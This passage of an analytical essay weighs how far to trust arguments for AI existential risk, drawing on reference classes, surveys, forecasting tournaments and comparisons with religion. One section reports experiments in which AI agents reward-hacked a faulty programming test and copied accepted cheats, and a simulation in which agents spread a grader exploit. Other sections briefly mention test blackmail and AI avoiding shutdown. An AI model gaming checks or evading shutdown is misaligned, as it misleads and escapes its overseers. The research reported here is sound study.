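Graves accepts that looking like a crank is evidence, but he says that "argument screens off evidence from authority". He means that a speaker's reputation matters only as a clue to whether there are good reasons for what he says. Once a listener knows those reasons, the speaker's reputation should no longer affect how likely the listener thinks the claim is. In symbols, P(claim | argument, speaker) = P(claim | argument), where P is the probability of the claim given whatever follows the bar.

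Suppose a geologist says that a rock is 300 million years old. A stranger has good reason to believe her because she is a geologist. But if she shows her measurements to a colleague who knows how to read them, he no longer needs to think about her qualifications. The measurements would be just as good if someone with no qualifications had made them equally well.

The stranger can look at the measurements too, but they will mean nothing to him. He can only form an impression of the argument, which depends on his own ability as well as on the argument's quality. He can still learn something from the geologist's qualifications that he can't learn from that impression.

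The two imaginary listeners show how much this matters. Suppose that 20% of the people who argue for true claims look like cranks, compared with 60% of those who argue for false claims, and that looking like a crank doesn't affect how convincing anyone is. Of the claims that the gullible listener accepts from crankish speakers, 18 are true and 3,564 are false. Each therefore has about a 0.5% chance of being true, half of what it was before he heard anything. For the discerning listener the figures are 18 and 297, so each claim has a nearly 6% chance of being true. The speaker's appearance lowers that chance, but the argument raises it by much more. Only a listener who never accepted a false claim could ignore appearances completely, as Graves's principle allows.

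Even experts rarely reach that standard, as one of Klement's examples suggests. A mathematician who has just finished an intricate proof of a surprising theorem wonders whether he can really have proved it, then reassures himself that he is careful and seldom makes mistakes. This is an argument from the origin of his belief, and a colleague could fairly weaken it by pointing out that he was under great stress or needed to publish. The case for AI risk is much less exact than a mathematical proof, so people who have studied it for years should also ask how they came to find it convincing. They may have a good answer, but they can't avoid the question by saying that they have read the arguments.

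Someone who distrusts his own judgement is also difficult to argue with. Cegłowski's householder dismisses whatever the robed visitors reply as "the inside view talking". He may be right to do so, but he could dismiss any reply this way, including a correct one. The visitors would do better to show him something he can check without following their reasoning. If they had correctly predicted the date and place of three earlier landings, for example, he would have to reconsider, despite their robes.

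### Ten headings and one resemblance

People whose positions fall between Cegłowski's and Graves's count the resemblance to a doomsday sect as evidence against AI risk, but only once. Counting it many times is an easy mistake. Suppose a listener gives the claim a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. She then notices that it resembles a sect's prophecy, and she thinks this resemblance is five times as common among false claims as among true ones. Her odds fall to 1 to 45, or about 2%.

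Cegłowski then gives her ten headings, from "Grandiosity" to "AI Cosplay", which overlap. Anyone who expects a machine of almost unlimited power will also expect it to do astonishing things, and will think that the stakes are enormous and that there is no time to lose. These features tend to appear together in true claims about very powerful things as well as in false ones. Once the listener has noticed one, the others should surprise her much less and add very little evidence. If she mistakenly treated each heading as a new piece of evidence with the same strength, she would divide her odds by five ten times and give the claim about one chance in 88 million.

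She could also count the resemblance twice without noticing. If she began with a low figure because most predictions of the end of the world have failed, she has already allowed for this being such a prediction and can't lower the figure again for the same reason. But if a group of risk proponents gave a date for the catastrophe and it passed without one, that would be new evidence against the group's judgement.

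### Choosing the comparison

Psychologists who study forecasting use "outside view" in a narrower sense than Cegłowski. They ask how often something happened in a set of similar past cases, called a reference class, and use that frequency as a first estimate. To predict how long a kitchen renovation will take, for example, someone would find out how long other people's renovations took before studying his own plans. This works well because kitchen renovations are common and fairly alike, but superintelligence has no obvious reference class.

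Cegłowski compares the belief that superintelligence is a threat to the beliefs of doomsday cults, which have never been right about the end of the world. But one could also compare it to predictions of new technologies, such as the aeroplane, that engineers said were possible and most people thought absurd, or to specialists' warnings about dangers in their own field. Such warnings are sometimes right, though the fear at Los Alamos that a bomb might set fire to the air was wrong. Graves suggests a comparison with earlier turning points in history. He admits that it would be surprising to live at one, but following the economist Robin Hanson, he lists four: the evolution of animal minds, the evolution of humans, the invention of agriculture and the rise of industry.

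Each comparison fits a different part of the claim. The history of technology can help someone judge whether people will build such a machine, but not whether it would be hostile to human interests. The history of cults is a record of predictions that the world would end, most of which had nothing to do with engineering. Someone could consistently use both and conclude that superintelligence will probably arrive, but that the people who expect it to kill everyone are probably wrong.

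One possible solution is to choose the class that shares the most features with the case. Klement gives an example in which this works. A man in a business suit walks into a convenience store, and an onlooker infers that he will buy something, since most such men do. Then the onlooker notices that he is also wearing a ski mask and brandishing a pistol. The onlooker should now compare him with armed men in masks rather than men in suits. In Cegłowski's story, robes and beads likewise move the visitors from the class of people with surprising news to the class of cults.

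A proponent can likewise add that some of these visitors hold chairs in computer science and build the machines they are warning about. Each added detail makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer cases to compare. Once all the details are included, the only case left is the one being judged, and its record is what the comparison was meant to predict.

One rough remedy is to use several reference classes at once. Suppose a forecaster thinks predictions like this come true 1% of the time if they are like cult prophecies, 10% if they are like forecasts of new technology and 20% if they are like specialists' warnings. If he weights these comparisons at 50%, 20% and 30%, his estimate is 0.5% + 2% + 6%, or 8.5%. Another forecaster, who accepts the same frequencies but gives cult prophecies a weight of 90% and the other two 5% each, gets 2.4%. To defend their weights, the two would have to discuss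 whether AI researchers know what they are talking about and how closely their reasoning resembles a prophet's, and so return to the merits of the argument, which the outside view was supposed to let them avoid.

### A hundred failures and the people left to count them

Even someone who accepts the comparison with cults can't conclude from it that the warnings about AI are certainly wrong. Suppose a hundred groups have predicted the end of the world and all of them were wrong. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance that the next case will be a success, after *s* successes in *n* cases, as (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). With no correct predictions in 100, the estimate is 1/102, or slightly less than 1%. It would be 1/12, about 8%, after ten failures and about 0.1% after a thousand.

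The rule assumes that every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely before one sees any cases. Each failure makes the higher rates less plausible, but no number of failures can rule out a very low rate. A 1% chance that everyone will die is not reassuring, since with eight billion people alive it means an average of 80 million deaths. A risk proponent could accept that estimate and go on working.

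A 1% chance is far too high for an ordinary doomsday cult's prophecy. By Laplace's rule, somebody who has seen a hundred prophecies fail should expect about one of the next hundred to succeed. Nobody believes this about prophecies based on numerology, because everyone knows that numerology has no connection with the fate of the Earth. People judge such a prophecy by how it was made and how the world works, as well as by the list of failures. Whether it is fair to dismiss AI risk in the same way depends on whether its proponents' reasoning has more connection with the facts, which a count of failed prophecies can't show.

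The record also can't include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to add it. People who study such predictions will always find that every one failed, however dangerous their world has been.

We can learn something from the list, although some proponents conclude that we can't. Suppose there are 1,000 safe planets, where each prediction of extinction has a 0.1% chance of coming true, and 1,000 dangerous ones, where the chance is 5%. After a hundred predictions on each planet, about 905 of the safe planets still have inhabitants, compared with about six of the dangerous ones. Historians on all 911 planets will report a hundred failures out of a hundred. A historian who doesn't know whether her planet is safe can still work out that it probably is, since more than 99% of the surviving planets are. Philosophers disagree about whether people may treat their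 own survival as evidence in this way, but those who object need to explain why a man who has survived fifty rounds of Russian roulette shouldn't suspect that the gun is empty.

Survival is much weaker evidence about a new danger. People whose planet has escaped a hundred plagues and comets have learned something about plagues and comets, but little about a machine that nobody has built before. Warnings about smaller disasters are a fairer test of whether people who predict catastrophe know what they are talking about, because when they are right about an epidemic or a burst dam, someone usually survives to record it.

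## What studies, forecasts and experiments say about trusting the argument

Cegłowski suspected that very clever people might be unusually easy to convince that AI is dangerous, but he offered no data. Some data now exists, though most of it comes from research on slightly different questions.

### Clever people and their own side

Intelligence helps people avoid most of the errors that psychologists study. In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) report that more intelligent people were less prone to almost every bias in their early research. Open-minded thinking, the habit of looking for evidence against one's own view, also predicts fewer errors, but it doesn't seem to reduce myside bias, the tendency to find and favour arguments for what one already believes. In one of their studies, people produced more arguments for their own position than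 against it, and open-minded people did so about as much as everyone else. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* reports two studies that compared myside bias with fifteen measures of how people differ, including how readily they question their first answer, and found no reliable link with any of them.

A bolder theory, associated with the legal scholar Dan Kahan, is that skill with numbers makes partisans more biased. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an invented example. Among cities with gun control, crime rose in 223 and fell in 75. Among cities without it, crime rose in 107 and fell in 21. At a glance, gun control looks bad because 223 is more than 107. But crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of the others, so the cities with gun control did better. According to the theory, an opponent of gun control likes the first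 answer and stops there, while a supporter who is good with numbers keeps working until she finds the second. People who are bad with numbers get it wrong whichever side they are on. The gap between the two sides should therefore be widest among people who are best with numbers.

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tested Kahan's pattern on five contentious issues with a large representative sample of Americans and did not find it. People read a table more accurately when its result suited their politics, but numerate people were more accurate whether or not it suited them. Other researchers also failed to reproduce the pattern in a preregistered study, according to *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* had more mixed results. Numerate people were better at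 telling two fictitious studies apart, but the data were inconclusive on whether they favoured their own side any less.

So there is little sign that cleverness makes people more gullible. It may not protect them from favouring what they already believe, whether they admire Cegłowski or Bostrom. These experiments mostly concern opinions people already held, so they may not apply to someone who is hearing about superintelligence for the first time and has no side to defend yet.

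### What the arguments do to newcomers

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes four polls that tested the arguments on about 570 people in all. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments (one of them a control), rated how compelling it was, and gave the estimate again. In the first poll, people were much more likely to lower their estimate than to raise it. Every argument, including the control, scored between 2 and 3 on average on a scale from 1 to 5. The appeal to expert opinion, which proponents use constantly, did worst, and arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control did best.

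*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports another test, of 1,063 people, in which existential risk was the least persuasive theme about AI in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best. This is only weak evidence against Cegłowski's suggestion that the belief might be a "memetic hazard", because he was thinking of clever people and long arguments, while the test gave short messages to ordinary people.

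An event at Harvard in March 2026 came closer to what he had in mind. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues, and the audience had another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey before and after. Asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or something similarly bad if companies developed it largely unimpeded, they gave an average estimate of 50.5% before the event and 56.9% after it.

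Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, seven raised their estimate and one lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers.

Cegłowski might say that an hour with a skilled speaker had made people who knew little more frightened and more certain, while Soares might reply that these people had the most to learn. The survey results fit both explanations. People who had heard a great deal about the danger arrived with much the same estimates as people who had heard little, which counts against Cegłowski because it suggests that the arguments had not become more persuasive with exposure. But everyone there had chosen to spend an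 evening on a book with that title, so even the newcomers were unusual. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to a nearly identical question.

### Eight weeks with the other side

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested what happens when people with opposed views argue for months. The 169 participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which it describes in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, were either experts on particular dangers or superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. The participants had incentives to share their best arguments and discussed them for four months, but neither side materially changed the other's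 views.

The institute tried again with a smaller group in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the project. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts worried about AI. The worried experts had been recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good). The groups read, forecast and argued for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

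At the start of the debate, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The worried side accounted for nearly all the movement in percentage points, but odds are a fairer measure for such different numbers. The sceptics' odds rose by about a fifth and the worried group's fell by a quarter, so both shifts were small and proportionally similar. The worried group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' before the debate and about 210 times afterwards. Many participants said that the arguments weren't why they had changed their forecasts.

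Each group could summarise the other's case well, so their disagreement wasn't simply a misunderstanding. They reasoned differently. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Cegłowski complained about this habit, but it may not be a matter of taste. One reader of the summary suggested that people who predict a break with history need a theory to explain why it will happen, while people who expect more of the same can point to the record.

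Another reader thought the result very bad for the worried side. He wrote that if an argument can't move intelligent people whom the institute picked for their record of good predictions, it is probably not good enough to overcome the usual presumption against long, complicated arguments about the future. This inference is reasonable but limited, because the institute chose the sceptics for their strong disagreement with the other group. People whom the arguments convert easily were therefore unlikely to be among the sceptics, and people who could easily be talked out of their worry were unlikely to be in the worried group.

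The debate is evidence against the most alarming version of Cegłowski's suspicion, since eighty hours of exposure to the arguments, with believers there to press them, did not convert a group of very capable people. It gives some support to a milder version, that people's beliefs about AI risk depend a good deal on the company they keep. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk over time, which suggests that this influence applies as much to the sceptics as to the believers. It is also normal for people in such projects not to change their minds. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, when researchers asked scientists who had worked with an opponent whether either of them had changed their beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% gave a complicated answer.

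### Right about the machines

Someone who can't judge the arguments might ask instead whether the people making them have been right before. The journalist Dylan Matthews changed his mind partly because he thought they had been. In 2015 he went to a conference of effective altruists expecting to hear about malaria nets and caged hens, but everyone wanted to talk about AI. He wrote in Vox that he feared speculation about a technology that didn't exist would distract the movement from the world's poorest people. Eleven years later, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, he wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong".

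Matthews had relied on a form of outside view, reasoning that if AI was going to be so important, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. None of them were, so he took a small group's excitement as a reason for doubt. He now thinks those institutions are worse at prediction than he had assumed, or have less reason to try. People from the small group have also made some good forecasts. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford predicted the AI developments of 2025 very accurately, though they greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and when Matthews wrote, the total was heading for $650 to $700 billion.

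Matthews now works for Open Philanthropy, which has been renamed, so he isn't a neutral judge. He also picked these forecasters after seeing how their predictions turned out. He concedes less than the title of his piece suggests. He says his mistake was dismissing the possibility that AI would transform society, rather than rejecting any particular estimate of the danger, since the people he had met in 2015 disagreed about the danger. He still doubts that AI-directed robot factories will appear in the desert soon.

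Matthews also cites the Extropians as a case of such speculation "going badly wrong". They were a group of futurists, most active in the 1990s, who expected technology to defeat ageing and take people into space. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok has examined their track record. The group overlaps with today's AI-risk community, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky both wrote on the Extropians' mailing list. Anyone who credits that community with its successes therefore has to decide whether to count the Extropians' failures too.

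The 2022 tournament gives a fairer test, because the participants recorded their forecasts before anyone knew whose would be accurate. By 2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On four measures of progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

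The experts were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, though. They expected it to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. People's accuracy did not correlate significantly with how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was, so the results so far are no guide to whom to trust about the danger. More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

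Being right about AI progress is a different achievement from being right about AI danger, and figures from the 2023 debate show how different. If only a very powerful AI could cause the catastrophe, then

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe, given powerful AI).

The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. Dividing each group's risk estimate by these figures gives the chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives, which is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group. Medians don't strictly divide like this, but the gap between the groups is too large for that to matter. If the sceptics became certain that powerful AI was coming, their risk estimate would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%. Matthews, by contrast, doubted the technology itself in 2015. Someone who raised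 the chance of powerful AI from 10% to 90%, and changed nothing else, should think a catastrophe nine times as likely.

The pace of progress does matter somewhat to the danger, though. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median worried participant said 2045. The sceptics were confident partly because they expected change to be slow, but AI has progressed faster than superforecasters expected. That should make the sceptics somewhat less sure that society will have centuries to adapt.

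In April 2023 the data scientist Sarah Constantin published an essay explaining that she was not an "AI doomer", mostly because she thought current methods would never produce a real mind. She withdrew that argument in *Rethinking AI*. She had thought researchers too cliquish and lazy to try anything difficult, and had overlooked how strongly large sums of money select for the ones who will. She now expects the industry to build minds as intelligent as people's sooner or later, though she says she doesn't yet know what would follow. She still believes that nobody can master the physical world without experimenting on it.

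### Agents with a faulty test

When Cegłowski called AI risk string theory for programmers, Graves, replying for MIRI, conceded that the difficulty of testing was a serious problem. Nobody can experiment on a superintelligence, but researchers can now test a smaller claim the argument depends on, that a machine will pursue what its makers measure when this differs from what they want. In current systems this is called reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

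*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. The instructions forbade the agent to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told it to stop and explain if it could not finish the task properly. The agent could honestly submit correct code and fail, or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the expected wrong answer.

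Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could see each other's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced this to a single sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. When lone agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while 4 of 68 team members who saw neither the sentence nor any earlier work did. Once a team's record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

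Agents often copied a cheat even after it was caught. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Each cheat was then shown to another agent, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of those 172 agents went on to cheat. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82% when the record had marked it as accepted.

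Vaid also placed a single cheat in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But when these networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule.

The experiments were narrow, since every task was a programming problem with a faulty test and about four fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but nobody planted one in a Google DeepMind simulation that Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 472*. In that simulation, 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems. After about an hour they had correctly solved 37. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and word of it spread through their shared library. Within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the other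 34.

Unlike the other models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid is cautious about this result because other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models did. Still, it means that capable models do not inevitably cheat.

Before each experiment, Vaid recorded a protocol with numerical predictions in the project's repository, and the results could have contradicted them. Part of the case for AI risk can therefore now be tested by experiment, unlike string theory. But Vaid did not test whether an agent would seize resources or resist being switched off, and these experiments can't show what a machine would do once it was too powerful for anyone to stop.

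### A theory that fits everything

A year before Vaid's results, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three founders of the AI company Mechanize, argued in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the central claims of risk proponents were still untestable. They had an obvious interest in the matter, and begin by remarking that their critics say their work will destroy the world. They criticise the book by Yudkowsky and Soares and ask for a theory that makes predictions about earlier systems. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from a hostile superintelligence.

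Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives an AI alien preferences that only loosely match what its makers want. They say a friendly model was trained to seem friendly and could have many other goals underneath. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say this of anyone. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous or planning to poison everyone, but nobody seriously suspects poisoning without specific evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares also count it as evidence of alien drives when models cheat on code or blackmail someone in a test. Barnett and colleagues answer that people do these things too. Vaid's results somewhat support them here, because he had predicted from research on human conformity that agents would copy what their group accepted.

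Readers discussed the essay at length under the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum. One objected that preferences needn't be alien to be dangerous, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be a disaster. This makes it less reassuring to call the models' faults human, although another reader pointed out that it replaces Yudkowsky and Soares's argument with a different one. A third said that some dangerous behaviour would not appear until systems were very capable, so its absence today proves little. That may be true, but it is exactly the kind of argument Barnett and colleagues object to.

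A more technical dispute concerned how closely training controls the result. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected humans for having children but produced a species that likes ice cream. Barnett and colleagues say that evolution could adjust only genes, which contain nothing a person learns in life, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in a network. A reader replied that engineers adjust those connections only through a simple measure of error and a standard rule for reducing it. The reader argued that both would fit easily into DNA, so engineers have less fine control than Barnett and colleagues imply.

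Proponents may deserve little credit even for their successful predictions. Reward hacking was known before MIRI existed. In a 1998 paper that one reader quoted, two researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. Barnett and colleagues themselves consider reward hacking one of the most plausible future risks, but they expect developers to find and fix such faults one version at a time, as happened with cars and aeroplanes. Claude's record in Vaid's experiments looks like an example of this gradual fixing, but the other models' records show that a fault known since the 1990s can be hard to remove.

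Some defenders of Yudkowsky say that the charge of untestability applies equally to his critics. If one person expects very capable AI to kill everyone and another expects it to stay friendly, they may predict the same events until the end, and then neither view is more testable than the other. This is a fair reply to an opponent who makes no other predictions, but everyone still has to treat evidence consistently. A proponent who takes the other models' cheating as evidence of danger has to take Claude's 84 honest reports as at least slight evidence against danger.

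*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* says that the arguments for a likely catastrophe are unfalsifiable and have little evidence behind them, but that this doesn't make them wrong, and that judging them depends heavily on how far one trusts theory. Constantin adds that if people can know in advance whether AI will be fatal, they will have to know it by abstract reasoning. She thinks such reasoning is usually less trustworthy than reasoning based on plenty of evidence, and that people may not have enough information to do more than guess.

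The participants in the 2023 debate named observations that would change their minds. A strong candidate was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said real demonstrations would persuade them, though theory had not, and the worried group said they would be less worried if years passed without any. But the Forecasting Research Institute calculated that even one of the best questions they found would, on average, close only 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair of opponents.

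## Whether the belief has the shape of a religion, and what would follow

Few of the people who spent weeks or months debating AI risk changed their minds, whichever side they were on. Cegłowski had called the believers' view "a form of religion" and said its arguments are hard to uproot because they appeal to religious instincts.

In Cegłowski's account, believers get the comforts of faith without first believing in God. They imagine building an all-knowing, all-powerful machine, an idea even a committed atheist can accept. They believe it will be benevolent if the programmers do their work properly and the Devil if they don't. Since the fate of the world is in the balance, everyone has to act now, and Cegłowski adds, "And of course, they need money!"

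The belief also includes eternal life. Cegłowski counted four ways of getting it, and asked what other belief system offers as many forms of "scientifically proven immortality". A kind AI could invent tiny medical machines that keep the body young. It could scan people's brains, including frozen ones, and run them on a computer. It could reconstruct the dead from videos, records and other people's memories. And if our world is already a simulation, whoever runs it may have kept backups.

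In his reply for MIRI, Matthew Graves agreed that people should worry about ideas that play to their biases. But he pointed out that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that medicine can actually do it. Telling them apart requires looking at the arguments and the results.

A cancer hospital also warns of death, asks for money and offers a longer life, so these features alone can't discredit an idea. But alignment research has no equivalent of the hospital's recovered patients, because nobody can point to a catastrophe it has prevented. People who hear about AI risk therefore have to judge the reasoning, much like someone in 1650 choosing between a priest and a physician who promised to cure the plague but had no better results.

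### Hoping for the end and dreading it

Scholars of religion made the comparison before Cegłowski did. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), Robert Geraci, who teaches religious studies, identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: people feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. He finds all three in popular books about robots.

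Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, draws mainly on the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. They complain that human beings learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. In the new world they predict, people will live forever as software in cyberspace, computers will bring back the dead as simulations, and intelligence will spread through the universe until even "dumb" matter thinks. They regard all this as both inevitable and good.

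That is a poor description of what risk proponents believe. Moravec thought antisocial software would sell badly and companies would soon stop making it. Bostrom thinks companies may build a machine that kills everyone, in which case nobody would get any of Cegłowski's four immortalities. Geraci's three elements therefore fit the optimists much better than the people Cegłowski was attacking. But the two groups share a history through the Extropians, whose institute Geraci lists among the organisations that spread Moravec's and Kurzweil's ideas.

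A warning can also have a religious shape. In the Bible, Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days, but they repent and God spares it. Risk proponents likewise announce a disaster in the hope of preventing it. Geraci and Robinson's *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* presents several papers, including one by the anthropologist Beth Singler on "existential hope" and "existential despair". *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) begins with Moravec and Kurzweil and then turns to today's "AI doomers". Thelot calls the superintelligence they fear a "quasi-magical entity" and then lists dates on which people expected an apocalypse.

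In *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Singler and Watts apply the comparison to the whole field of AI. They say one can view AI as a millenarian project, awaiting a transformed world, because its ultimate goal of matching human intelligence always seems to lie in the future. If so, the resemblance to religion counts against investors who expect AI to make everyone rich as much as it does against people who expect it to kill everyone.

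The question is difficult partly because "religion" can mean almost anything in this debate. Geraci uses the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. By that standard, Cegłowski's talk is religious too, since he spends much of it comparing people with cats, emus and minds sixty thousand times as clever as ours. Geraci also borrows Chidester's phrase "authentic fake" for fraudulent practices that still serve real religious functions, such as giving people a community and a sense of purpose, which a belief can do whether it is true or false.

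Geraci's comparison with Japan suggests that religion affects what people expect of machines. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. In 1928 some people prayed to a golden automaton that looked like a Buddhist sculpture. Japanese writers also connect robots with religion, but Geraci found that their story differs from the Western one, which is about escaping the body. If engineering alone had produced the Western story, we would expect to find it wherever engineers build robots. Western readers therefore have some reason to wonder whether it appeals to them because it is familiar.

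Geraci is interested in the influence of these ideas whether or not they are plausible, and their religious shape has been a poor guide to their accuracy. In 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a special report on the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence is supposed to surpass ours. According to Geraci, most contributors agreed that a computer could equal the human brain in principle, but nearly all thought this was at least centuries away. That looks far too slow now that AI systems have achieved gold-medal scores in the mathematical olympiad and can do half a day's programming. Kurzweil, for all his spiritual enthusiasm, has predicted the pace of progress better than the cautious engineers did.

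The writer Venkatesh Rao offers a psychological explanation in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism* (Rao, 2021). Rao argues that clever people do well in our civilisation and therefore overestimate how much cleverness matters in the universe. They imagine becoming permanently successful superhumans, then worry that machines will get there first. Rao thinks it is no accident that the same people want to live forever. But clever people would probably be the first to take an interest in a real danger from clever machines. Rao also compares general AI to a time machine, which nobody will get by building better aeroplanes, and this argument is at least about the machines rather than the people who worry about them.

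### A basket of beliefs

Transhumanists think technology can free people from limits such as ageing and death. Under the heading "Transhuman Voodoo", Cegłowski said that anyone persuaded by AI risk has to accept a whole set of other beliefs. He listed molecular machines, an end to scarcity, the uploading of minds, the resurrection of the dead and the colonisation of the galaxy. He admitted he had never quite understood the last of these.

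Gray replied that beliefs often cluster because they rest on similar principles, but they remain separate. Someone can think alignment is important and also think that molecular machines are unfeasible or that colonising the galaxy would be an unprofitable waste. Gray is right. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, tiny factories release nerve gas from every square metre of the globe. A reader who learned that such factories were impossible could reject that scenario and still worry about an AI that used ordinary laboratories.

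Gray added that if AI turns out to be as important as he expects, some extreme predictions about it must be true. An accurate forecaster at the start of the Industrial Revolution would also have sounded extreme, but so would many inaccurate ones, so a prediction's strangeness is no reason to accept it or rule it out.

The strangest item is the simulation argument. Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine a historian in the far future who wants to know what would have happened if Hitler had captured Moscow in 1941. She runs a simulation so detailed that the people in it are conscious, and her university's ethics board won't let her turn it off. Eventually the simulated people invent computers and start simulations of their own. If one real world contains 999 simulated ones of the same size, someone who can't tell which world she is in has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being in the real one.

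Cegłowski calls the idea that we live in a simulation "a powerful solvent for sanity". In a simulation, he says, the dead could rise if the administrator had a backup, and anyone who could reach the administrator would have a hotline to God. He objects that a simulated world gives its inhabitants no information about the world that runs it. This objection is more damaging than he seems to notice. The argument assumes that beings outside our world have computers, curiosity and a reason to run simulations, and we infer all of this from our own world. If our world is no guide to theirs, we can't estimate how many simulations they run.

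Gray finds the simulation hypothesis "deeply questionable" for a different reason. Our universe seems continuous, or nearly so, and he doubts that such a universe could easily simulate itself, because the computer would need too much memory. He would take the idea more seriously if the world looked blocky, like the video game *Minecraft*. He also rejects Cegłowski's suggestion that 2 + 2 might equal 5 in the world above, because mathematics doesn't depend on the physical facts of a universe. He adds that the hypothesis is no argument for or against work on AI safety, since people in a simulation would still die if a machine killed them.

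Members of this circle have themselves noticed that some of its ideas resemble religion. In 2010 Roko, a user of the forum LessWrong, suggested that a future superintelligence might torment simulated copies of people who had known it was possible but hadn't helped to create it. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the idea, saying it had psychologically harmed some readers. Others on the forum said they had already heard the same idea in Sunday school. Gray's case for alignment research doesn't depend on such ideas, but the episode supports Cegłowski's claim that people who follow this kind of reasoning a long way can frighten themselves badly.

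### A teardrop for every life

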